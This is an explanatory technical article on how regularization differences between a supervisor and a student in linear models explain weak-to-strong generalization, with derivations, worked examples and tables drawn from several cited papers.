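# Regularization mismatch between supervisor and student as a source of weak-to-strong gains

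## How can a linear model show a student beating its supervisor?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model trained only on the labels of a less accurate model becomes more accurate than that model. The model that produces the labels is the supervisor ("teacher" in most papers), and the model that learns from them is the student. The effect is surprising because a student that matched its training labels perfectly would repeat all of the supervisor's mistakes. Much of the theory uses linear models, for which researchers can compute both models' errors exactly. In many of its results, the student's advantage comes from regularization, meaning the penalties, stopping rules and choices of input features that keep a model from fitting its training labels too closely. Roughly, a supervisor that regularizes too little fits noise, and a student that regularizes differently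 can filter out some of it. Results from 2026 cast doubt on whether this difference in regularization is necessary.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, named the effect and documented it in large language models. They fine-tuned a small model (trained it further on a particular task) with correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels alone. The small model was a "GPT-2-level" model from the same series as GPT-4, though later papers often call it GPT-2. On a set of 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the small model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels. The fraction was lower on other tasks. On chess puzzles, it ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting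 which chatbot replies people prefer, it was roughly 10%.

The result matters for the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good from bad. Nobody can reliably rate a million lines of intricate code, so the human becomes the weak supervisor, and in the experiment the small model stands in for the human. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this substitution may make the result look too good. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, errors included, whereas GPT-4 was not comparably trained to imitate small models. GPT-4's training text also already contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) still used the same proxy. In that work, AI agents searching for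 better training methods raised the recovered fraction from 0.23 to 0.97 on a pair of small models, but their best method gave no statistically significant improvement on a production model. Benchmark scores that vary this much with the training method are hard to interpret on their own, which is why a model simple enough to solve is appealing.

### The two-stage setup

A linear model predicts by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the products. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani study a version of the experiment in which the supervisor and student are both linear models with d coefficients each.

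1. Fix a list of true coefficients, β*. The right answer for an input x is xᵀβ*.
2. Draw n_t inputs and give each the noisy label y = xᵀβ* + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ².
3. Fit the supervisor to these labels. Call its coefficients β_t (t for "teacher").
4. Draw n_s fresh inputs and let the supervisor label them: ỹ = xᵀβ_t. These are the pseudo-labels. They contain no fresh noise, only whatever is wrong with β_t.
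5. Fit the student to the pseudo-labels, which gives β_s.
6. Compare both sets of coefficients with β* on new inputs.

The score in the last step is the excess risk, the expected squared distance from the right answer:

R(β) = E[(xᵀβ − xᵀβ*)²]

R(β) leaves out σ², the error no predictor could avoid, which would add the same amount for the supervisor and the student. When the inputs are isotropic (equal variance in every direction), R(β) is ‖β − β*‖², the squared distance between the coefficients β and β*. The weak-to-strong gain is R(β_t) − R(β_s), which is positive when the student has lower error than the supervisor.

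The ratios γ_t = d/n_t for the supervisor and γ_s = d/n_s for the student compare each model's number of coefficients with its number of training examples. In one of Moniri and Hassani's simulations, d is 500 and each model is trained on 2,000 examples, so both ratios are 0.25. In another, the student is trained on only 416 examples, so γ_s is about 1.2 and the student has more coefficients than examples. Their formulas are exact in the limit where d, n_t and n_s grow with the ratios held fixed, but they also match simulations well at these moderate sizes.

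### Penalties, stopping times and features

The setup leaves open what "fit" means in steps 3 and 5, and that is where regularization enters.

Ridge regression chooses the β that minimizes

(1/n) Σ (y − xᵀβ)² + λ‖β‖²

The number λ is the ridge penalty; it adds a cost for large coefficients, so a larger λ pulls them harder towards zero.

Ridgeless fitting is the limit of that solution as the penalty vanishes:

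β = lim β(λ) as λ → 0

The model trains to convergence with no penalty. When several sets of coefficients fit equally well, it uses the one with the smallest norm.

Early stopping uses no explicit penalty. Training starts at β = 0, follows the gradient of the squared error, and halts at a chosen time τ:

dβ/dτ = (1/n) Σ x(y − xᵀβ)

Gradient descent fits the coefficients along high-variance directions of the input first, so stopping early leaves the others near zero. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) show that this is close to ridge regression. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance v, ridge with penalty λ keeps a fraction v/(v + λ) of the unpenalized solution, and stopping at training time τ keeps 1 − exp(−τv). No single λ makes these fractions equal in every direction, but they are similar when τ = 1/λ,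 and the error of early stopping in estimating the coefficients is then never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. This similarity is of some practical interest because Burns and colleagues found that their students also often did better when training stopped early.

A feature map φ is a fixed transformation of the input that comes before the fit:

f(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ

The model is still linear in its coefficients, but it can use only the features φ provides, at the scale φ gives them. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supervisor and student each apply their own matrix to a common set of basic features, and the matrix can drop some features and stretch others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses two-layer networks whose first layer is random and frozen, so a weak model differs from a strong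 one only in its number of random features. Moniri and Hassani point out that stretching a feature has the same effect as penalizing its coefficient less, so choosing a feature map partly means choosing a penalty for each direction.

The feature map, ridge penalty and training time together give a model its inductive bias, which is a preference among functions that exists before the model sees any data. A regularization mismatch is a difference between supervisor and student in any of these three.

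### The student as a filter

Everything that follows rests on one consequence of the setup. The ridge solution for a vector of labels y and a matrix of inputs X is (V + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n, where V = XᵀX/n holds the variances and covariances of the training inputs. The student's labels are Xβ_t. Substituting them gives

β_s = Fβ_t, with F = (V + λ_s I)⁻¹V

where V now comes from the student's inputs and λ_s is the student's penalty. So the student's coefficients are the supervisor's coefficients after a linear map, the filter F. Neither β* nor the supervisor's noise appears in F; the student's inputs and penalty settle it before the first pseudo-label arrives. In a direction of variance v, the filter keeps the fraction v/(v + λ_s) of whatever the supervisor had there. With early stopping the fraction is 1 − exp(−τv).

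A ridgeless student keeps the supervisor's coefficients unchanged in every direction its inputs cover. If it has at least as many examples as dimensions, its inputs ordinarily cover every direction, so it copies the supervisor exactly and gains nothing. If it has fewer examples (n_s < d), it drops d − n_s directions, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives gains for ridgeless pairs that differ only in their data.

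If the feature maps differ, the two lists of coefficients are no longer comparable, and it is easier to filter whole functions. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, write f for the true function, f + e for the supervisor (so e is its error) and T for the student's filter. The student's own error is then

T(f + e) − f = Te − (I − T)f

Here Te is the part of the supervisor's error that gets through, and (I − T)f is the part of the truth that the filter takes away. Squaring, and subtracting from the supervisor's risk, gives the gain:

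gain = (‖e‖² − ‖Te‖²) − ‖(I − T)f‖² + 2⟨Te, (I − T)f⟩

The bracketed term is the error the filter removes, and the next term is the signal it loses. Without the last term, the student would beat the supervisor exactly when the filter removes more error than signal. The last term vanishes for every possible truth and error only if T is an orthogonal projection, a filter that keeps some directions whole and deletes the rest. For ridge and early stopping, the last term can help or hurt the student. It helps when the supervisor's coefficients overshoot the truth, which partly cancels the student's shrinkage, and hurts when they are already too small, which makes that shrinkage worse. If the supervisor's error is unrelated to the signal and zero on average, the last term averages to zero and the simple rule holds on average.

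An example with two inputs illustrates the rule. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 0.1. The true coefficients are β* = (1, 0), so only the first input affects the outcome. The supervisor has the first coefficient right but has fitted noise in the second, giving β_t = (1, 1). Its excess risk is 0.1 × 1² = 0.100. Several students then train on unlimited pseudo-labelled inputs, so V equals the true variances.

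| Student's rule | Kept in direction 1 (signal) | Kept in direction 2 (noise) | Student's excess risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ_s = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.033 | +0.067 |
| Early stopping, τ = 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.040 | +0.060 |
| Feature map with input 1 only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | +0.100 |
| Ridge, λ_s = 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.251 | −0.151 |

The moderate ridge student shrinks the signal coefficient by 9% and the noise coefficient by half, which is a net benefit at these variances. The heavily penalized student removes nearly all the noise but still performs much worse than the supervisor, because it also halves the signal.

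The student gains only because the noise lies in the direction that the filter shrinks most. If the roles are exchanged, so that the truth is (0, 1) and the supervisor is (0.32, 1), the supervisor's excess risk is still about 0.10. But the student with λ_s = 0.1 now keeps 91% of the noise and half of the signal, and its excess risk is about 0.110, slightly worse than the supervisor's. Li and Cai give a starker example with a projection filter. The supervisors in their two cases have the same average squared error, 5, yet the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the large error lies in a direction that the student cannot represent. Whether the student beats its supervisor therefore depends on the direction of the supervisor's errors as well as their size.

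In certain models, there is some reason to expect the supervisor's errors to fall where the student learns little. In the random-feature setting of Medvedev and colleagues, the supervisor trains on unlimited clean data, so label noise plays no part. But it has few features, and they are not aligned with the directions that carry the signal, so even its best fit puts some weight on directions where the true function has none. When the true function lies in the high-variance directions, much of this misplaced weight falls in the low-variance ones, which a student that stops training early barely learns. Wu and colleagues also describe the student as a spectral filter, but in their analysis the error it filters includes noise that the supervisor accumulates during training. Both accounts assume that the signal lies in the high-variance directions, and the exchanged example above shows what happens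 when it does not.

Li and Cai note that the filter picture applies only when the student's predictions are linear in its training labels, a condition that fails if someone re-tunes the penalty for each new set of labels or if the student learns new features as it trains.

### Fine-tuning as a linear model

That last exception might seem to exclude GPT-4, which is not a linear model of anything. The argument for using one anyway is that fine-tuning often moves a network's weights only a little. For weights θ close to the pretrained weights θ₀, the network's output is approximately

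f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the change of weights. Its feature map is the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each weight. Pretraining fixes this feature map before fine-tuning begins. The approximation is good as long as the gradient hardly changes during fine-tuning.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, using 16 or 64 training examples per class. Eight tasks consistently behaved as the linear picture predicts, by thresholds the researchers set by hand. Several did not, including question classification and two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspect that the prompts for those tasks were worded in a way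 that didn't make the tasks similar enough to pretraining.

A penalty can also keep fine-tuning close to linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalize distance from the pretrained weights and prove a bound on how far the fine-tuned network can then drift from its linear version. In their main experiments, also on RoBERTa-base, accuracy hardly changed until the penalty became very strong, when it fell from about 80% to 75% on a test of grammatical acceptability. They note that without such a penalty, fine-tuning does not always stay close to linear.

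Burns and colleagues tested a cruder linear model, a linear classifier on the strong model's frozen final-layer activations. Trained with correct labels, it averaged 72% on a subset of their language tasks, against 82% for full fine-tuning. The ten-point gap does not measure the error of the approximation above, because those activations are a much poorer feature map than the full gradient, but it is a reason not to treat a frozen representation as the whole model. The two-stage setup also simplifies by starting its student from zero, whereas a fine-tuned network starts from f(x; θ₀), which may already be a decent guess at the answer. Linear theory can therefore show that a mechanism is sufficient for a gain and predict when it should fail, but determining whether that mechanism produced the gain in GPT-4 requires experiments on networks.

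## When does the student gain nothing?

A student can improve on its supervisor only by giving different answers. Let q be the supervisor's function minus the student's, so that q is the part of the supervisor's output that the student fails to absorb. If e is the supervisor's error, the student's error is e − q, and

gain = ‖e‖² − ‖e − q‖² = 2⟨e, q⟩ − ‖q‖²

where ⟨e, q⟩ is the average of e(x)q(x) over new inputs. Li and Cai use an equivalent formula for linear students, but the algebra holds for any student, including a neural network.

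According to the formula, the student can gain nothing in two ways. If q = 0, the student has copied its supervisor and gains nothing, however bad the supervisor is. If q is not zero but is uncorrelated with e, the student has changed the supervisor's answers without correcting anything, and is worse by ‖q‖². This happens when the supervisor has no errors left that a student could predict.

### Exact copying

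The filter F already implies that a ridgeless student with enough inputs copies its supervisor. A direct proof, which also extends to larger students, assumes that the student has the supervisor's features and no penalty, and that at least d of its pseudo-labelled inputs are linearly independent:

1. The pseudo-labels are Xβ_t, where X is the matrix of the student's inputs.
2. The choice β = β_t fits these labels with zero error. A student trained to convergence therefore also reaches zero error, which means Xβ_s = Xβ_t.
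3. So X(β_s − β_t) = 0. Since X has d linearly independent rows, the only vector it maps to zero is the zero vector, and β_s = β_t.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that Gaussian inputs with some variance in every direction meet the condition with probability one once n_s ≥ d. The proof does not depend on β*, the label noise or how the supervisor learned. With 500 coefficients, 500 pseudo-labels are enough, and adding more changes nothing.

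A larger student does no better if its features can express the supervisor's function. The student can again reach zero training error, so once converged it agrees with the supervisor on every training input. If those inputs determine a unique function in the student's class, it agrees everywhere else too. The number of inputs needed depends on the dimension of the function class, which can be much smaller than the number of coefficients. In the random-feature model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, each feature is a random linear combination of p input coordinates. Features beyond the first p add no new functions, so a student with more than p features copies the supervisor exactly from slightly more than p pseudo-labels.

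Medvedev and colleagues observed the same thing with nonlinear features. Their student had 16,384 random ReLU units (units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise), and each supervisor had between 16 and 256. The student had lower error than its supervisor when training stopped at the right time, but the same error at convergence.

Extra capacity also cannot supply what the supervisor lacks. Suppose the truth is x₁ + x₂, the two inputs are uncorrelated, and the supervisor can use only x₁. Its labels then depend only on x₁, and an unpenalized student with access to both inputs will learn a coefficient of zero for x₂. Wu and colleagues prove the general version. If the supervisor cannot represent part of the truth that the student could, the student does worse than it would with true labels, even with unlimited pseudo-labels.

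Classifiers can also copy their supervisors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives an example in which very coarse rules label some of the texts, and the student is a classifier whose only input is which words a text contains. The student can minimize its training error by reimplementing the rules. It then repeats the rules' labels on the texts they cover and has trivial performance on the rest.

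A ridgeless student with fewer inputs than dimensions does change the supervisor's answers, but with isotropic inputs the change usually hurts. Averaged over the random directions that the student drops, its risk is

R(β_s) = (n_s/d) R(β_t) + (1 − n_s/d) ‖β*‖²

and ‖β*‖² is the risk of predicting zero for every input. The student's risk therefore lies between the supervisor's risk and the risk of a model that has learned nothing. For example, if γ_t = 0.25, σ² = 1 and ‖β*‖² = 1, an unpenalized supervisor has an excess risk of about 0.33, and a student with half as many inputs as dimensions has about 0.67. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concludes that isotropic inputs rule out a gain for ridgeless pairs, which is correct as long as the supervisor does better than predicting zero.

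### A supervisor with nothing left to correct

No change that the student makes to the supervisor's answers helps on average if the supervisor has already extracted everything that its training data reveal about β*. Ridge regression extracts all of this information in one standard setting.

Assume that β* comes from the prior N(0, I/d), so its coefficients are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1/d, and that the label noise is Gaussian with variance σ². After the supervisor's data (X, y) are known, the probability density of the true coefficients is proportional to

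exp(−‖y − Xβ‖²/(2σ²) − d‖β‖²/2)

This posterior is itself Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak. The peak is the β that minimizes the sum of the two terms after the minus signs. Multiplying that sum by 2σ²/n_t turns it into

(1/n_t)‖y − Xβ‖² + (σ²d/n_t)‖β‖²

which is the ridge objective with penalty

λ_t* = σ²d/n_t = σ²γ_t

Ridge regression with this penalty therefore returns the posterior mean, the average of β* given the data. In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, Dobriban and Wager (2015) compute the limiting test error of ridge for every penalty and find that this same penalty minimizes it, whatever the covariance of the inputs. With 500 dimensions, 2,000 examples and σ² = 1, the optimal penalty is 0.25.

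No student without information of its own can have a lower average squared error than this supervisor. The argument has four steps.

1. Let Z stand for everything that determines the student: the supervisor's training data, the student's fresh inputs, its initialization and any randomness in its training. "Without information of its own" means that, once the supervisor's training data are known, the rest of Z is independent of β*.
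2. Take a new input x and any prediction p that depends only on x and Z. Its expected squared error is

   E[(p − xᵀβ*)² | x, Z] = (p − xᵀE[β* | Z])² + Var(xᵀβ* | x, Z)

   The variance term is the same for every student, so the best prediction is p = xᵀE[β* | Z].
3. Because the rest of Z adds nothing about β*, E[β* | Z] is the posterior mean given the supervisor's data, which is β_t. The supervisor's own prediction is already the best one.
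4. Averaging over x and Z gives

   average student risk = average supervisor risk + E[(f_s(x) − f_t(x))²]

   where f_s and f_t are the student's and supervisor's functions.

Step 2 uses the fact that the mean minimizes expected squared error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states this for a wider family of losses called Bregman divergences. In the gain formula, ⟨e, q⟩ averages to zero, so the average gain is the average of −‖q‖², and the student does best by copying the supervisor. The steps don't depend on the student's size, penalty or architecture, so they apply equally to a small ridge model and a very large network.

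The argument also limits how well students of worse supervisors can do, since step 2 holds for any supervisor. With γ_t = 0.25 and σ² = 1, the optimal ridge supervisor has an excess risk of about 0.236 by Dobriban and Wager's formula. No student whose information comes from the same 2,000 labelled examples can do better on average. An unpenalized supervisor has an excess risk of about 0.333, so its student can gain at most about 0.097.

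For ridge students, Moniri and Hassani prove by direct calculation that there is no gain when λ_t ≥ λ_t*. Above λ_t*, the posterior-mean argument no longer applies, because an over-regularized supervisor makes correctable errors. But correcting them requires enlarging the supervisor's coefficients, and a ridge student with a positive penalty can only shrink them.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, also find zero gain in a setting that seems more favorable to the student. Their student retrains on the supervisor's inputs, using the best mixture of the true labels and the supervisor's predictions. When β* has the isotropic prior, this student beats the supervisor at every penalty except λ_t*, where the gain is exactly zero in the high-dimensional limit. The true labels don't help the student there because the supervisor has already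 used them optimally.

### What the argument assumes

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the student has no information of its own. Features that suit the task provide information about β*. Moniri and Hassani gave the supervisor the optimal penalty and let the student penalize one direction less than the others. When that direction was only weakly correlated with β*, the student never beat the supervisor, but with a stronger correlation it did so at some penalties. A pretrained starting point can have the same effect. Medvedev and colleagues note that if the student begins fine-tuning from a model that is already better at the task than the supervisor, there is no limit to how far it can surpass the supervisor. Unlabelled inputs also help if the signal tends to lie in high-variance directions, because the student can use them to identify those directions. Under the prior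 N(0, I/d), the inputs provide no information about β*, since it is equally likely to point in any direction.

This assumption also explains an apparent conflict with another line of work. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor: more disagreement, more gain. In the simplest case, the truth lies in the space of functions that the student can express, and the student projects the supervisor's function onto that space. Li and Cai's formula then gives a gain of exactly +‖q‖², whereas the posterior-mean argument gives −‖q‖². Both are right. In the projection case, the student's restricted features encode a true fact about the target, and whatever the student discards is certain to be error. With an optimal supervisor and no such fact, whatever the student discards is as likely to be signal. The size of the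 disagreement therefore cannot settle whether the student has gained. (Xu and colleagues also derive a gain from disagreement, when the student is close to what they call its "posterior mean teacher". That is the average supervisor given the student, a different object from the average truth given the data.)

Even if the prior on the coefficients is not Gaussian, ridge at λ_t* is still the best estimator among those linear in the training labels, as long as the prior's mean and covariance are the same. A ridge or early-stopped student of a ridge supervisor is also linear in those labels, so it still cannot gain on average. A nonlinear student might gain, for instance by setting small coefficients to zero when most of the true coefficients are exactly zero, because ridge does not make use of this sparsity.

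Step 2 uses squared loss. Under a different loss, the best prediction may be a different summary of the posterior, such as the median for absolute error. Here the posterior is symmetric, so its median equals its mean, but with a skewed posterior a student could do better than the supervisor on one measure and worse on another.

The result is also an average over tasks. A student that ignores its labels and always answers with some fixed β₀ is perfect on the one task where β* = β₀. For ridge models with isotropic Gaussian inputs, however, rotating β* and the inputs together leaves the expected risk unchanged, so the risk is the same for every β* of a given length. If ‖β*‖² is 0.5 instead of 1, the optimal penalty doubles to 2σ²γ_t, and a supervisor that still uses σ²γ_t is under-regularized and can be improved.

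Real data may not satisfy these assumptions, and a tuned supervisor penalty may not be optimal in the stronger sense. Dang and colleagues compared their best self-distilled student with the best-tuned ridge model on four datasets. The student did better on blog feedback and air quality, but not on crime rates or image features from CIFAR-10. These are not weak-to-strong gains, because the student is also trained on true labels, but they show that the best ridge penalty can leave correctable errors.

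### What "identical inductive biases" has to mean

The student gains nothing if its filter leaves the supervisor's output unchanged. Then q = 0, and the gain is zero for every true function, every draw of the noise and every measure of error, with no prior needed. The copying result can be summarized as saying that a student with the same inductive bias as its supervisor gains nothing, but only if "same inductive bias" refers to this condition, which having the same hyperparameters does not guarantee.

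| Setting shared by both models | Does the student's filter change the supervisor's output? |
|---|---|
| No penalty, at least d independent inputs | No |
| Same subset of features, no penalty, enough inputs | No; the missing features are already gone |
| No penalty, fewer than d inputs each | Yes; fresh inputs remove different directions |
| Same ridge penalty λ > 0 | Yes; each direction shrinks by v/(v + λ) again |
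| Same stopping time τ | Yes; each direction shrinks by 1 − exp(−τv) again |

Applying a filter twice has the same effect as applying it once only if the filter is an orthogonal projection. Ridge and early stopping are not, so a student with the same positive penalty as its supervisor always produces a different output, unless the supervisor's output is zero.

Whether the student's extra shrinkage helps depends on the supervisor. The optimal supervisor in the example above has a penalty of 0.25. A student with the same penalty and unlimited isotropic inputs multiplies each of the supervisor's coefficients by 1/1.25 = 0.8, which raises the average excess risk from about 0.236 to 0.267. If the shared penalty is much smaller, the supervisor's coefficients are too large, and shrinking them again lowers the risk.

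## How does a different ridge penalty produce a gain?

An unpenalized supervisor fits some of the noise in its labels, which makes its coefficients too large on average. A student with a ridge penalty λ_s shrinks them. Shrinking removes signal as well as noise, but a small penalty still reduces the total error, because the error removed grows in proportion to λ_s, while the error added by losing signal grows only as λ_s².

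### The simplest case

Suppose the inputs are isotropic, ‖β*‖ = 1, and the supervisor is trained without a penalty on more examples than dimensions. Its coefficients are then β_t = β* + z, where z is fitted noise with mean zero. The supervisor's excess risk, v, is the average of ‖z‖². In the high-dimensional limit, v = σ²γ_t/(1 − γ_t).

If the student has unlimited pseudo-labels, its filter multiplies every coefficient by 1/(1 + λ_s). Its error is therefore

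β_s − β* = (z − λ_sβ*)/(1 + λ_s)

The noise z is unrelated to β*, so the cross term averages to zero when this is squared:

R(β_s) = (λ_s² + v)/(1 + λ_s)²

The student outperforms the supervisor when this risk is less than v, which simplifies to λ_s(1 − v) < 2v. If v is below 1, the student gains for every penalty between 0 and 2v/(1 − v). If v is 1 or more, the supervisor does no better than predicting zero for every input, and any positive penalty helps. The student's risk is lowest at λ_s = v, where it equals v/(1 + v).

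For example, let σ² = 1 and γ_t = 1/3, as with 500 dimensions and 1,500 labelled examples. The supervisor, which has no penalty, then has an excess risk of 0.50. Any student penalty below 2 gives a gain, and the best one, λ_s = 0.5, lowers the risk to 0.333. If the supervisor had used its optimal penalty, λ_t* = σ²γ_t = 1/3, its excess risk would have been about 0.303. The student therefore achieves about 85% of the reduction in risk that the supervisor's optimal penalty would have given.

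The remaining difference arises because the supervisor's training inputs don't cover all directions equally, even though the population is isotropic. In this example, the variance s of the training inputs ranges from about 0.18 in the worst-covered direction to 2.49 in the best. The supervisor fits more noise where s is small. Its optimal penalty allows for this by keeping a fraction s/(s + 1/3) of the unpenalized solution in each direction, which ranges from 35% to 88%. The student's fresh inputs don't reflect which directions the supervisor's sample covered badly, so the student keeps 67% in every direction.

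A student trained on the supervisor's training inputs would not have this disadvantage. An unpenalized supervisor satisfies XᵀXβ_t = Xᵀy, so ridge regression on its predictions for those inputs gives the same coefficients as ridge regression on the original labels. With λ_s = 1/3, that student would reach 0.303.

The comparison changes with the amount of labelled data. With σ² = 1 and unlimited pseudo-labels, the excess risks are:

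| γ_t | Unpenalized supervisor | Its best ridge student | Optimally penalized supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.303 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| 0.80 | 4.000 | 0.800 | 0.554 |

The gain is largest in the last row, where the student is also furthest behind a properly trained supervisor. A large weak-to-strong gain in this model is mostly a sign that the supervisor was badly regularized.

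### The exact formula

Moniri and Hassani (NeurIPS 2025) solve the problem for any supervisor penalty and a limited number of pseudo-labels. They assume isotropic Gaussian inputs, Gaussian label noise and the prior β* ~ N(0, I/d), so ‖β*‖ tends to 1 as d grows.

Their formula depends on how unevenly a finite sample covers the input directions. When d/n approaches γ, the sample variances s follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. The average of 1/(s + λ) over that distribution is

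m(λ; γ) = [√((1 + γ + λ)² − 4γ) − (1 − γ + λ)]/(2γλ)

Write m_t1 for this average with the supervisor's λ_t and γ_t, and m_s1 for the average with the student's λ_s and γ_s. The corresponding averages of 1/(s + λ)² are m_t2 and m_s2, which can be computed as −∂m/∂λ. Moniri and Hassani's Theorem 4 states that the student's test error minus the supervisor's converges to

Δ = (σ²γ_t − λ_t)(m_t1 − λ_t m_t2)(λ_s² m_s2 − 2λ_s m_s1) + λ_s² m_s2 (1 − λ_t m_t1)

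The weak-to-strong gain is −Δ. The expression becomes much easier to read after grouping it into four quantities, two for each model:

- A = 1 − λ_t m_t1 is the limit of ⟨β*, β_t⟩, the supervisor's alignment with the truth.
- B = (σ²γ_t − λ_t)(m_t1 − λ_t m_t2) is the limit of ⟨β_t − β*, β_t⟩. It measures the supervisor's overshoot, and is positive when shrinking β_t slightly would bring it closer to β*.
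- c₁ = λ_s m_s1 is the fraction of a direction that the student removes, averaged over directions.
- c₂ = λ_s² m_s2 is the average of that fraction squared.

In these terms,

gain = 2c₁B − c₂(A + B)

where A + B is the limit of ‖β_t‖². The formula follows from expanding the square of the student's error, which is the supervisor's error β_t − β* minus whatever the student removed from β_t. Because the student's inputs are isotropic and independent of the supervisor's, the directions that the student happens to cut most are random relative to β_t, and only the averages c₁ and c₂ matter.

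The supervisor's excess risk is 1 − A + B. In the simplest case above, A is 1, B is v, c₁ is λ_s/(1 + λ_s) and c₂ is c₁².

The first term of the gain is the benefit of correcting the overshoot, and the second is the harm from cutting. For a given average cut c₁, this harm is smallest when the student cuts every direction by the same fraction, because c₂ is as small as c₁² only in that case. A limited sample of pseudo-labelled inputs makes the cuts uneven. In the example with γ_t = 1/3, the best student's risk is 0.333 with unlimited pseudo-labels, 0.341 with 5,000, 0.361 with 1,500 and 0.426 with 600. The best penalty falls from 0.5 with unlimited pseudo-labels to about 0.34 with 1,500.

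The formula contains no comparison between λ_s and λ_t. The student's penalty has to suit the supervisor's overshoot, but that does not by itself mean it must differ from the supervisor's penalty.

### When some penalty works

The sign of the overshoot B is the sign of σ²γ_t − λ_t, because its other factor is always positive. An under-regularized supervisor (λ_t < σ²γ_t) therefore has coefficients that need shrinking. How badly they need it depends on the ratio of overshoot to alignment, which simplifies to

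ρ = B/A = (σ²γ_t − λ_t)/√((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t)

For an unpenalized supervisor with more examples than dimensions, ρ is just v. The student gains when ρ/(1 + ρ) is greater than c₂/(2c₁), and the student's number of pseudo-labels determines whether any penalty can satisfy this. Moniri and Hassani's Theorem 5 distinguishes three cases:

1. If λ_t ≥ σ²γ_t, no student penalty gives a gain.
2. If λ_t < σ²γ_t and γ_s < 1, every student penalty between 0 and some upper limit gives a gain.
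3. If λ_t < σ²γ_t and γ_s > 1, a gain requires ρ to exceed a threshold, and the student's penalty may then have to lie between a lower and an upper limit.

In case 2, the student has more inputs than dimensions, so its inputs cover every direction. A very small penalty removes a very small fraction of the component along each direction, and the squares of these fractions are negligible. The term that adds error therefore vanishes faster than the term that reduces it, as in the simplest case.

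In case 3, the student drops d − n_s directions, however small its penalty. As λ_s approaches zero, c₁ and c₂ both approach 1 − 1/γ_s, the proportion of missing directions, so the harm no longer vanishes faster than the benefit. Moniri and Hassani explain the lower limit by noting that the student loses information and needs more regularization to compensate. In the formula, more regularization can help because a larger penalty also shrinks the directions the student keeps, which spreads its total shrinkage more evenly across all directions. If the penalty is too large, the student removes nearly everything and the advantage disappears again.

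The ratio c₂/c₁ is smallest at λ_s = γ_s − 1, where it equals (1 + r)/2 with r = √(1 − 1/γ_s). Substituting this into the condition for a gain gives the threshold:

(σ²γ_t − λ_t)/√((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t) > (1 + r)/(3 − r)

The inequality printed in Theorem 5 contradicts Theorem 4 because it is reversed and has the wrong sign before one of its square roots.

The threshold is near 1/3 when the student has almost as many inputs as dimensions, and it rises towards 1 as the number of inputs falls. In the example with γ_t = 1/3, ρ is 0.5, which exceeds the threshold only if γ_s is below 1.125. With 500 dimensions and fewer than 445 pseudo-labels, no ridge penalty can make the student better than its supervisor.

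The gain may be very small. If ρ is below 1/3 and the student has only slightly more inputs than dimensions, case 2 guarantees a gain only for penalties very close to zero, where the student hardly differs from its supervisor.

### The simulations

Moniri and Hassani ran two simulations with 500 dimensions, varying both penalties and averaging ten trials for each pair. They found that the results closely matched the formula. The supervisor had 2,000 labelled examples in both simulations, so γ_t was 0.25. The noise level σ was 1 in the simulation with 2,000 pseudo-labels and 2 in the one with 416.

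The second design needs its higher noise to produce a gain. With 416 pseudo-labels, γ_s is about 1.2 and the threshold is about 0.54. If σ were 1, ρ would be at most 1/3, its value for an unpenalized supervisor, and no pair of penalties would produce a gain. With σ = 2, ρ is 1.33 for an unpenalized supervisor and falls as λ_t rises, reaching the threshold at λ_t ≈ 0.33. The optimal penalty λ_t* is 1, so a supervisor whose penalty is between 0.33 and 1 is under-regularized, but a student with 416 pseudo-labels cannot improve on it.

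The following ranges come from the formula, with σ = 2 throughout:

| λ_t | Supervisor's excess risk | Student penalties that give a gain, 2,000 pseudo-labels | Student penalties that give a gain, 416 pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | Any | Any |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | Below 6.0 | 0.01 to 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | Below 2.5 | 0.05 to 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | Below 0.81 | None |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | None | None |

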